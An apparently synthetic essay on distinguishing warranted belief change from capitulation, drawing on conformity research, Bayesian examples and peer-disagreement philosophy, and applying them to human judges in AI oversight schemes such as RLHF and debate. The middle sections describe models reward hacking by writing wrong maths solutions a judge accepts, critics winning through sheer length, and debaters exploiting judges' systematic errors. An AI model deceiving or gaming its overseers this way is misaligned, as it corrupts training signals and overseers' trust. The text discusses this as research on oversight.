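# Telling warranted belief change from capitulation in live argument

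## Changing one's mind and giving way

A person who ends an argument by agreeing may have learned something or may have simply given way, and may use the same words in either case. The difference matters whenever somebody else relies on the answer. Social psychologists have studied how such agreement comes about since the 1930s. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems, took up the question more recently, because several of their proposals for supervising AI depend on people judging who is right after listening to an argument.

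Suppose a woman tells a colleague that Reno, Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles. She is right, by about a degree and a half of longitude, although many people picture the whole California coast as well west of Nevada. The colleague disagrees, arguing fluently and at length that California is on the ocean, that Los Angeles has beaches, and that Reno sits in the desert on the far side of a mountain range. She answers some of these points but can't answer others, and after ten minutes she says "you're right".

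The colleague may have given her a good argument. If her answer came from a half-remembered quiz, and he reports that he looked at an atlas last week, she has some reason to change her mind even though he misremembers the map. She may have deferred to him because he grew up in California, without weighing anything he said. She may still think what she thought before and have agreed out of politeness. She may be so tired that the point isn't worth another minute of argument. Or he may have made claims faster than she could check them, until she took her own silence as a sign that he had won.

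A warranted update is a change of belief in the direction, and of about the size, that the information received supports, judged by what was available at the time. Yielding, or capitulation in everyday speech, is a change of stated or held belief beyond what the information supports, caused by pressure, status, fluency or fatigue. Neither depends on whether the person ends up with the truth. The woman who trusted the atlas report moved from a right answer to a wrong one and may still have updated as she should, and someone who accepts a correct answer only because a bully shouted at them has yielded. Probability theory addresses how far information ought to move a belief, while psychology addresses what actually moved it. For the second question, the older psychological literature offers two distinctions.

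### Saying, believing and the reasons for either

Compliance is saying that one agrees while privately keeping the old belief, whereas acceptance is privately adopting the new belief, for good or bad reasons. The distinction owes much to the psychologist Herbert Kelman's article *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) recounts an earlier doctoral study in which seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed one group to support the message, with instructions and the offer of an assured reward, and left another group much freer. The pressed pupils conformed more in their essays, but their attitudes, measured by questionnaires before and after the message, changed less than those of the freer pupils.

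Two categories soon seemed too few. Religious converts and people who had gone through "thought reform" did believe what they professed, yet their beliefs stayed dependent on outside support. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes. In compliance a person accepts influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification the person accepts it to keep up a valued relationship with the influencer, or to be like them. In internalization the new view fits the person's own values and no longer needs its source. (Kelman defined compliance by its motive. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, define it by its result, public agreement without a change of private attitude, and the word has that sense from here on.)

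The experiment behind the 1958 article tested predictions based on these processes. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible or, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires: one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only kept the speaker in mind, and one that did neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude only on the first questionnaire. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it on the first two, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three. If someone expresses an attitude only in front of a certain audience, that therefore reveals something about how the person came to hold it. This is also why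 *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* questions how much researchers can learn from watching people adjust the opinions they express in public.

The second distinction concerns causes. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that psychologists used "group influence" as a name for several different things. They defined normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations, which it feels good to meet and alienating to disappoint. A person goes along to be liked or to avoid conflict. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People sometimes say things they disbelieve because others believe them, and sometimes take an opponent's view as evidence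 without wanting to agree with the opponent.

In their 1955 paper, Deutsch and Gerard counted people's expectations of themselves among the sources of normative influence, and found that people who had first written down their own judgment went along with a mistaken group less often. The wish to be consistent can therefore hold someone to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one, so refusing to change one's mind is no proof of careful thought. Deutsch and Gerard also noted that a person may well defer to a trusted measuring instrument that contradicts their eye about which of two lines is longer, and thought that nobody could call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". A chatbot is a less clear case than a device that reports a length, because it also produces praise, objections and insistence.

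Psychologists commonly link the two distinctions. Sowden and colleagues report the usual view that compliance arises primarily from normative influence and acceptance from informational influence. This works as a rule of thumb, but the pairing does not always hold. The woman may sincerely come to believe that Los Angeles lies farther west because she admires her colleague and likes to see things as he does, which is close to Kelman's identification. She may also treat his fluency as a sign that he knows geography. That is informational influence and the resulting belief is sincere, although speaking fluently has little to do with knowing longitudes. Or his report about the atlas may move her from near certainty to doubt, and she may then say "you're right" to end the conversation, expressing more agreement than she has.

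*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* holds that people actually update their beliefs only in private acceptance. This is correct about belief, but it leaves open whether they had good reason to update. For example, the students who heard Kelman's credible speaker kept their changed attitude when nobody was watching, but that speaker differed from the others in introduction and self-presentation, both of which the experimenter could supply at will. Showing that someone means what they say therefore rules out compliance, but they may still have yielded.

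### What a live opponent adds

A newspaper column about Reno and Los Angeles could contain every claim the colleague made, but a reader can put it down, reread a sentence or look at a map, and the columnist never learns which paragraph failed to convince. A live opponent hears her objection and replies to it. This can help her, since a reply to her actual misunderstanding may clear it up faster than any general text. But it also lets an opponent who is wrong find the point she knows least about and keep pressing it.

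Someone in a live argument has only seconds to answer. If she can't think of a rebuttal in that time, that is little evidence that none exists, though people easily treat it as strong evidence. An opponent who wants to win has further advantages over one who wants to find out the truth, because the first can choose each claim for its effect. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes human trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous wording or through arguments with flaws that were hard to find. AISI also notes that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert partly from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. This skill is useful as long as confidence goes with knowledge, but someone who has practised sounding confident can exploit it.

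People may also give way to avoid the social consequences of holding out. *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* examines how a majority's anger may make a dissenter feel rejected and conform to regain acceptance. The researchers expected this pressure to be stronger when the group could see the final decision. They also considered that it might act mainly on people who disagreed only slightly, since those far from a group's position may care less about belonging to it. An argument between colleagues over a minor fact fits that description fairly well.

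Deutsch and Gerard suggested that giving in once makes a person more open to further influence. In their 1955 experiment, participants who started with the harder task, judging lines from memory, made more errors in the group's direction over the whole session than those who started with the lines in view. This result fits their suggestion, but people who start with a hard task may also learn to rely on others, whether or not they have given in. If the suggestion is right, a small concession in the second minute of an argument could make a person easier to sway in the tenth.

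### Judges whose verdicts train AI systems

AI developers depend on large numbers of people in a position like this woman's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers, people say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Often a second model first learns to predict these preferences, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Correctness affects training only through the rater's preferences. Some developers replace the human rater with another AI model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), but oversight as a whole still "bottoms out in human judgement", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts it. The paper warns that errors people make under time pressure end up trained into the system.

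The arrangement works as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such hard tasks, human approval does not indicate correctness, so training directly on approval is not enough. Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions, one about making good use of limited human oversight and the other about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of what follows about them concerns proposals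 and experiments.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced one of these proposals, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a judge who could never have found an error alone may recognise it when a debater points it out. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

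In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They gave each statement in a pair to a separate copy of the same model. The two copies argued for three turns each, in at most 100 words a turn, and people without expertise in the subject then chose between the statements.

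Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. In the version that Carro and colleagues used, the judge questions the consultant over several rounds, and the consultant defends the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. They treat this as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues the other side. The conversation about Reno was in effect a consultancy with the wrong answer assigned, and a second colleague arguing for the right answer would have made it a debate. Human judges in the experiment became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives one reason, citing earlier work in which many errors in consultancies with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However,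 the comparison may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing a consultant to argue for falsehoods weakens consultancy as a baseline, and its own comparison drops that requirement.

In all these schemes the judge's verdict can serve as a reward in training, so giving in can affect more than a single conversation. When the woman gives in to her colleague, she ends up with a false belief about a map. But when a judge gives in to a model under training, the training reinforces whatever behavior won the verdict, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it with other judges and on other questions. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many verdicts, but a model can learn to exploit a tendency that judges share, such as siding with the longer or more confident answer when tired, because doing so is rewarded every time.

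Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this process with a weaker AI model as the judge. They used maths problems so they could check the answers independently of the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic slowed the decline, although in early trials the critic won nearly every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. These results show the mechanism in a model, but not how quickly people would give way under the same treatment.

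For human judges, the case still rests largely on argument. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI presents an analysis in which debaters steer towards subjects where a judge errs systematically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that training on the approval of worn-down raters would produce systems that reward the conditions of their own poor oversight. A judge who never changed their mind would not solve the problem, because their verdicts would contain only what they already believed. The schemes need people who change their minds only in response to evidence.

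### Four tests

Nobody can tell from a single "you're right" whether the speaker changed their mind or gave way. But researchers can change one feature of the exchange at a time and see whether the agreement changes with it.

The first test is to let people answer again in private. If they return to their old answer, their agreement was compliance. This test identifies people who agreed out of politeness, but not those who sincerely believe the new answer on bad grounds.

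The second test is to remove the evidence from an argument while keeping its fluency, confidence and length. If beliefs change just as much without the evidence, then the evidence did not cause the change.

The third is to switch sides, so that the same arguer defends the false answer as well as the true one. If the arguer wins equally often from both sides, the listener has little reason to treat losing the argument as evidence about which answer is true.

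The last method is to ask the person again days or weeks later, when they are no longer tired and their opponent has gone. Agreement that has faded by then may have depended on the situation, but people also forget good arguments, and false beliefs can last.

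## When a change of mind is warranted

The four tests can help to show what caused a change of mind, but anyone who wants to call the change too large must also know how large it should have been. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. A person who is 90% sure of an answer expects to be right nine times for every time they are wrong, so their odds are 9 to 1 in favour. When new information arrives, they multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the information is if the claim is true than if it is false:

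new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however impressive the information seemed. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

### The same objection twice

Suppose the woman in the argument about Reno is 90% sure that it lies farther west than Los Angeles. She knows from years of working with her colleague that he objects to 80% of her wrong statements and 20% of her right ones. This time he shakes his head and gives no reason. He is four times as likely to object when she is wrong as when she is right, so her odds of being right fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, and her confidence should fall to about 69%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 statements she makes with this much confidence, 900 are right and he objects to 180 of them, while 100 are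 wrong and he objects to 80. She is therefore right in 180 of the 260 cases where he objects.

She should become much less confident but still give the same answer. She would be capitulating if she sincerely said "you're right" at this point, and ignoring evidence if she stayed at 90%. His silence would also have been evidence, and would have raised her confidence to about 97%.

Suppose he then repeats the objection, louder. She already knows that he disagrees, and people generally repeat an objection they have just made whether or not it is correct. The repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and she should stay at 69%. If she mistook each repetition for a fresh objection, she would drop to 36% the second time he objected and 12% the third. That fall would be warranted if the three objections came from three people with the same record who had reached their views independently.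 If he gave a new reason, it would be new information with its own likelihood ratio.

### Skilled advocates

Some people argue for a claim because it is their job. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and an advocate would argue for it either way. Going by his record, he finds a case that listeners like her consider convincing 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If he finds one this time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which raises her odds from 2 to 3 to even, so she should now give the claim a 50% chance. The increase is small because he would quite often have found a convincing case even if the claim were false, though it may feel too small to her when she can find no fault in his argument.

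Being persuaded is weaker evidence that a claim is true when the persuader is more skilled. A stronger advocate finds a convincing case 98% of the time for true claims and 95% of the time for false ones. The ratio is then only about 1.03, so the same listener should move from 40% to about 41%.

This holds for the kind of skill that helps with false claims. If an advocate convinces people of a fraction *f* of false claims, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*f*, however well he does with true ones. For the stronger advocate, that limit is about 1.05. Someone who convinced people of 98% of true claims but only 30% of false ones would move the listener to about 69%. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of skill real arguers have.

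The listener learns more from the stronger advocate's failures than from his successes. He fails to produce a convincing case for 2% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so when he fails, her confidence in the claim should drop from 40% to about 21%.

These calculations assume she has learned only that she found the argument convincing. If the advocate also mentions something she can check, such as a line on a map, the result of her check has its own likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on his eloquence. So a brilliant advocate can greatly change a careful listener's belief if he gives her something to verify.

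### What interested parties leave out

An advocate who never lies can still mislead by choosing what to show. Suppose that ten tests bear on a claim, and that each has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The advocate has seen all ten results and shows the listener three, all favourable. The listener again starts out 40% confident in the claim.

How far three genuine results should move her, and in which direction, depends on how they reached her. If someone had drawn them at random, each would multiply her odds by 1.5, and she should move to about 69%. But he chose them. If he had time to show only three, he could show three favourable ones whenever at least three existed, which happens 99% of the time if the claim is true and 83% of the time if it is false. Together they then multiply her odds by only about 1.19, and she should move to 44%.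 If she knows that he was free to show all ten, she should infer that the other seven were unfavourable, since he would have shown her any that helped. Three results for and seven against should take her down to about 12%.

If a listener assumes that an advocate has no favourable results beyond those he shows, an advocate with four does better to show all four, and the same goes for five, six and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with even a biased source disclosing everything. It depends on the listener knowing how much the source has to disclose. If the advocate might simply have found nothing more, he can withhold bad results without the listener being able to tell.

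A natural remedy is to hear a second interested party with the opposite aim, but opposed interests alone don't guarantee that this helps. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that, under certain conditions, when interested sources find it burdensome to conceal or falsify information, more disclosure by one encourages more by the other. When disclosing verifiable information is the burdensome part, each source discloses less if it expects the other to disclose, and adding a source can leave the receiver worse off. This bears on debate as an oversight method, where a second debater may well help the judge but finding checkable evidence takes effort.

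### Judging by what was available

As with the atlas report, a listener in any of these examples may follow the rule exactly and still end up further from the truth. The woman who drops to 69% was right about Reno, but she couldn't tell whether the objection was one of the 180 mistaken ones or one of the 80 correct ones.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for the same standard for language models. They hold that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available when the model makes it. The model doesn't know the right answer at that point, good evidence sometimes points the wrong way, and a bare assertion sometimes turns out to be true. Judging the revision by its outcome would fault the model for not using information it didn't have.

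A person's response to new information can also be sound while the resulting belief is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder, although he has five pets and a creaky old house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder must be downstairs. That inference is right given what he believed, but he has no good reason to think there is an intruder. Here, "warranted update" refers to the step Jack took after the search, so someone can make a warranted update even if their initial belief was foolish.

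Researchers nonetheless score most experiments by correctness. They can look up whether an answer is true, but they seldom know what a participant already believed or how much reason the participant had to trust the other party. Without knowing both, they can't calculate how much the participant's belief should have changed. Correctness is a reasonable substitute for that calculation over many questions, because people whose confidence matches their record and who weigh new information accurately will become more accurate on average. It works less well for a single conversation, and it can fail altogether when the experimenters have supplied misleading evidence, because the participants who weigh that evidence most carefully may be the ones who reach the wrong answer.

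### Correction and abandonment

Even as a stand-in for whether a change of mind is warranted, measuring correctness takes more than one number, because accuracy after an argument mixes two kinds of change. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the abandonment rate is the share of initially right answers that the person gives up. Two judges might each answer 100 questions, get 50 right, hear arguments and answer again.

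| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 30 | 12 |
| Right answers abandoned | 20 | 2 |
| Right at the end | 60 | 60 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 24% |
| Abandonment rate | 40% | 4% |

Both judges improve by ten points, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. But Judge A ends up right on 30 of the 50 questions that A first got right and on 30 of the 50 that A first got wrong, so A's final answers reflect nothing that A knew at the start. Judge B keeps 48 of the 50 right answers. B changes wrong answers six times as often as right ones, so a change by B is real evidence that the old answer was wrong. A changes wrong answers only 1.5 times as often as right ones.

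If the judges knew more at the start, with 80 right answers each, and kept the same two rates, Judge A would fall to 60 and Judge B would rise to about 82. Someone who had picked A based on the first experiment would then have a judge who becomes less accurate by listening.

A low abandonment rate isn't necessarily good, because a person who never changes an answer, even a wrong one, has a rate of zero. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that models less swayed by users were also less willing to accept well-supported corrections. They therefore ask evaluators to measure both resistance and useful updating.

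Abandoning an answer doesn't always show yielding, either. Suppose a person is 60% sure of each of her answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 60 of them. The colleague who objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones looks through the list and objects to 32 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Her confidence in those 44 answers should fall to 27%, so she should switch them all. She will then have 80 right answers, with a correction rate of 80% and an abandonment rate of 20%, and she will have had good reason to give up each of the 12 right answers. If she had been 90% sure of every answer, she should have switched none of them, and neither rate would have shown the warranted fall in her confidence. Researchers can detect such changes if they ask for confidence as well as answers.

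### Disagreement between equals

A colleague who objects to 80% of wrong statements and 20% of right ones is right four times in five, while the woman is right nine times in ten. If he were as reliable as she is, he would object to 90% of her wrong statements and 10% of her right ones. His objection would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and her odds of being right would fall from 9:1 to 1:1. So on a yes-or-no question, if they make their mistakes independently, learning that an equal disagrees should lower her confidence from 90% to 50% before she hears any of his reasons.

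Philosophers call such an equal an epistemic peer, and they dispute whether people should concede that much to one. The view that they should is called conciliatory. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 a person while the other gets $45. They have done this many times and been right equally often when they differed, and neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks it clear that each should lose confidence in their own figure, and suggests they should end up giving the two figures roughly equal credence.

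Christensen gives a reason for the two friends not to simply keep their opinions and respect each other's. In his example, two doctors have studied the same patient. One gives theory A a probability of 65% and theory B 35%, and the other reverses these probabilities, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that a doctor who prescribes it while granting that the colleague's opinion has just as much support is putting the patient through agony on the assumption that their own opinion happens to be the more accurate one.

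In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) states the conciliatory position precisely, as the equal weight view. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given to being right before you thought the issue through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Elga supports this with the case of two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes name different winners. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, that friend could add up the disputes and become nearly certain of being the better judge, without ever learning who had won a race. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that no one may favour their own verdict just because it is theirs.

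The reference to circumstances keeps the equal weight view from being too demanding. If the sum comes to $28 and a friend announces $280, one needn't treat the two answers as equally likely, because most people would have said beforehand that a friend whose answer strikes them as insane has probably made a mistake. If the friend is equally appalled by $28, and each has been wrong about half the time in similar past disputes, the view again implies that each is equally likely to be right.

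Critics object that the view makes people spineless. On nearly every question in politics or philosophy, some informed and intelligent acquaintance disagrees, so a person who gave all of them equal weight would apparently have to give up every conviction. Elga denies that this follows and distinguishes clean cases, such as arithmetic, from messy ones.

Steadfast philosophers reject the view itself and hold that one may sometimes keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a confidence of 0.7 in a hypothesis and the other slightly lower. Each thought the other's figure perfectly reasonable before they met and still does, so Kelly sees no reason for either to move. Defenders of equal weight can answer with the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports only one degree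 of confidence, so at least one of the two is mistaken. The thesis seems much less plausible for fine differences of confidence than for plain belief and disbelief. But Kelly points out that defenders of equal weight need fine differences to state their own view, because otherwise they could not say how an atheist and an agnostic should meet halfway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a second example of Kelly's, about shared mistakes. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.3 in some hypothesis, but one person misreads it and holds 0.7, and another misreads it more badly and holds 0.9. They meet and settle on 0.8. Kelly thinks their agreement can't make 0.8 reasonable when the evidence they both have still supports 0.3. On his total evidence view, both the opinions of peers and the original evidence count. One reply is that the two responded reasonably to each other's opinions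 and merely carried their earlier error along. Another is that a logician who has checked a subtly flawed proof, and has had a capable colleague check it too, surely has good reason to trust it.

In live argument, the dispute matters most at the start, when the other person has said only that they disagree. If the conciliatory view is correct, it is warranted to drop to 50% confidence when an equal disagrees, but if Kelly is correct, that drop may be too large for someone who had read the evidence properly. Both views concern how much evidence a peer's judgment provides, and neither gives a reason to move further because the peer sounds annoyed or holds a higher rank.

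### Arguments one cannot refute

The harder situation comes later in the conversation, when the other person has given reasons and the listener can't find anything wrong with them. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, later reposted on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander rejected the common view that honesty then obliges her to accept the conclusion. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when he read other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, the story of Noah's flood couldn't record both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit.

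Alexander concluded that false arguments about ancient history convinced him as well as true ones did. An argument's persuasiveness therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct Bayesian response was to ignore it and keep his previous opinion, which he took from professors of archaeology. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. It is the extreme version of the strong advocate example. Someone who adopts it will agree that an argument makes complete sense and still decline to change their mind.

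One objection is that this licenses dogmatism, since anyone who dislikes a conclusion can say that clever people can prove anything. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander concedes part of this. In some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, and people there would use the same defence against this true claim. He also thinks only people who never quite learn the attitude can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He himself uses it only on notoriously deceptive subjects he knows little about, but he thinks most people should use it far more widely.

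A blanket refusal to update can also produce large errors. A listener who ignores one argument with a ratio of 1.5 stays at 40% when she should be at 50%. If five advocates with that record independently find convincing cases, she should be at about 84%, but if she ignores them all she will still be at 40%. The defence depends on the ratio being close to 1, which has to be checked. Alexander had some evidence that it was, because he had been convinced by theories that could not all be true. He also meant to ignore good arguments as well as bad ones, which is different from invoking learned helplessness only against unwelcome conclusions.

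The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the charge of dogmatism more openly. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues from three premises. First, people can know something controversial even when every step of an argument against it seems compelling and they can't find the flaw, just as people know that things move despite Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Second, if something a person knows gives them a decisive reason to act, they should act on it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is, in ordinary situations, a decisive reason not to let it raise one's confidence in its conclusion. So a person who knows that a conclusion is false knows that the argument for it is misleading, and should disregard the argument. Philosophers have long treated this result as a paradox because it seems to allow people to dismiss all future evidence against whatever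 they know.

Fantl answers that the principle applies only to those who do know. It can be true even though people who wrongly think they know will misapply it, just as people might misapply the true rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. He even thinks amateurs can sometimes keep their knowledge more easily than experts. Amateurs expect to miss the flaw in a technical argument, so missing it is little evidence against what they believe, whereas an expert who misses it should worry. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur gives this protection. Fantl allows that amateurs may lose their knowledge if they learn that an expert couldn't find the flaw either.

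The principle gives incomplete advice to someone in the middle of an argument. She wants to find out whether she was right, and Fantl acknowledges that he offers little guidance on when people know that they are. Using degrees of confidence partly solves this problem. If she is 99% sure of something and hears an argument that is ten times as probable if she is wrong as if she is right, her confidence should fall to about 91%. She keeps her belief and may reasonably decline to act on the argument, but she has taken it into account, and a second independent argument of the same strength would bring her confidence close to 50%.

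### Evidence that divides people

So far each listener has known how reliable the other party was. People often disagree about that, and then the same evidence can warrant opposite changes of mind. Suppose two people each give a claim an even chance, and a witness asserts it. An honest witness would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A hostile witness tries to mislead, so the figures are reversed. Under Bayes' rule, a listener who is 80% sure that the witness is honest should move to 74%, while one who is 80% sure that the witness is hostile should move to 26%.

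*Change My View*, a paper by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia prepared for a 2026 conference, builds an account of persuasion on such cases. It represents a person's beliefs as a network in which background beliefs, such as who is trustworthy, determine how evidence bears on the disputed claim. Earlier work by Jern, Chang and Kemp and by Freeborn had shown that two fully rational people with different background beliefs can move apart after seeing the same evidence. The 2026 paper analyses a simpler chain, in which the evidence bears on one background belief, that belief bears on the claim, and both people move in the same direction. After they see the evidence, their gap on the claim equals their gap on the background belief multiplied by how much that belief matters to the claim. This final gap also narrows when one person's starting view of the background belief moves towards the other's,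 but the paper's claim that it narrows in strict proportion is wrong.

Their example is the Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans polled were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. This fits the account, but we could see the same results if people had paid little attention to the testimony and sided with their party.

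Freeborn and colleagues infer that a persuader should first seek agreement on the background beliefs, and propose that conceding a point may achieve this. They looked for signs of it in 3,051 discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in the replies. Concession predicted a delta most strongly, with a regression coefficient of +0.86, followed by empathy at +0.39. The coefficients were negative for challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and, more surprisingly, for logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16).

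These figures are weaker support than they look. The analysis didn't control for topic or reply length, people had checked few of the labels, and "logical reasoning" may have covered any reply that mentioned evidence, even one that used it badly. *Change My View?* (2026), a companion paper on the same data, also reports that the language model's forecasts of who would award a delta scored slightly worse than the simple reference forecast, even after adjustment.

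The interpretation is also uncertain. In one discussion, a poster argued that a well-paid dull job beats a badly paid enjoyable one. The reply that changed the poster's mind first agreed that this was true up to a point, then said that extra money matters less once a person is comfortable. Freeborn and colleagues interpret this agreement as bringing the two people's assumptions closer, so that the poster could give the rest of the reply its proper weight. But it may equally have worked by making the poster feel respected, and a dishonest arguer can open with the same words. On Freeborn and colleagues' account, two people who leave the same argument with opposite views may both have updated as they should, so an observer has to know what each assumed at the start before saying that one of them yielded.

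## How people yield to others without being convinced

The first of the four tests compares what people say in front of others with what they say in private. The results are easiest to interpret when everyone can answer the question correctly alone, because researchers then know what participants would have said without the others. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch used such a question when he asked people to compare the lengths of lines.

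### One student against a group

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes experiments in which 123 male college students each joined a group, usually of seven to nine people, who seemed to be fellow participants. Everyone looked at a card with one line and another card with three, and took turns saying aloud which of the three matched the first in length. The student spoke next to last. The others were working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Asch had told them not to argue with the student, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers.

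When 37 other students judged the lines without hearing anyone else's answers, they were wrong less than 1% of the time. Students who faced the group were wrong 36.8% of the time in those 12 rounds. About a quarter of them never gave a wrong answer, another quarter gave eight or more, and six were wrong all 12 times.

The group pressured the students but also gave them evidence. Deutsch and Gerard observe that someone with closed eyes might feel safe staking their life on a unanimous report like this one. A student who sided with the others because he wondered whether he was sitting at a bad angle was weighing what he had heard against what he saw.

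A student's public answer doesn't show why he gave it. Asch noticed that students sometimes compromised. When the group chose the worst line and the other wrong line was between it and the correct line in length, 49 of the students' 178 errors were the middle line. When the group's choice and the less wrong line erred in opposite directions, students picked the less wrong line in only 1 of 81 errors. A student could have chosen the middle line by honestly averaging what he saw with what the group said, or by looking for an answer that would offend nobody.

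Asking people afterwards why they conformed may not show whether they were convinced, since people can rationalize what they did. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a section of a psychology textbook, describes how Asch had some students answer privately instead. He arranged for them to arrive "late" and told them that the experiment had enough participants, but that they could listen to the others and write down the answers they believed correct. Conformity fell to about a third of its earlier level.

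A third of 36.8% is about 12%, so most of the wrong answers in the original experiment were probably compliance, meaning public agreement without private belief. But 12% is far more than the 1% for people who heard no one else answer, which suggests that some students had come to doubt what they saw.

However, the written version changed the participant's place in the group as well as the audience. A latecomer who writes while everybody else speaks is hardly a member of the group, and Sowden and colleagues warn that this difference may itself affect the answers. They also point out that the public and private answers come from different people, and expect that comparing the same person's public and private answers would be more sensitive.

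Asch's results also bear on Deutsch and Gerard's suggestion that giving in once makes a person easier to influence later. The second nine rounds repeated the first nine, and the average number of errors rose only from 2.11 to 2.29, which could easily be chance. Students were very consistent. Those who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 in the second, and those who made the maximum of six averaged 5.7. Asch could not tell whether this reflected a lasting trait or whether students stuck to the course they took in the first few rounds.

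### Anonymity, written answers and a shared prize

Deutsch and Gerard removed the audience by a different method. In their face-to-face condition, each student sat with three accomplices and judged two series of lines, one in view and one from memory. On average, the students followed a wrong majority on 7.08 of 24 opportunities. In the anonymous condition, four real participants sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed one another's answers but that the experimenters controlled. These participants followed the false majority 5.92 times on average.

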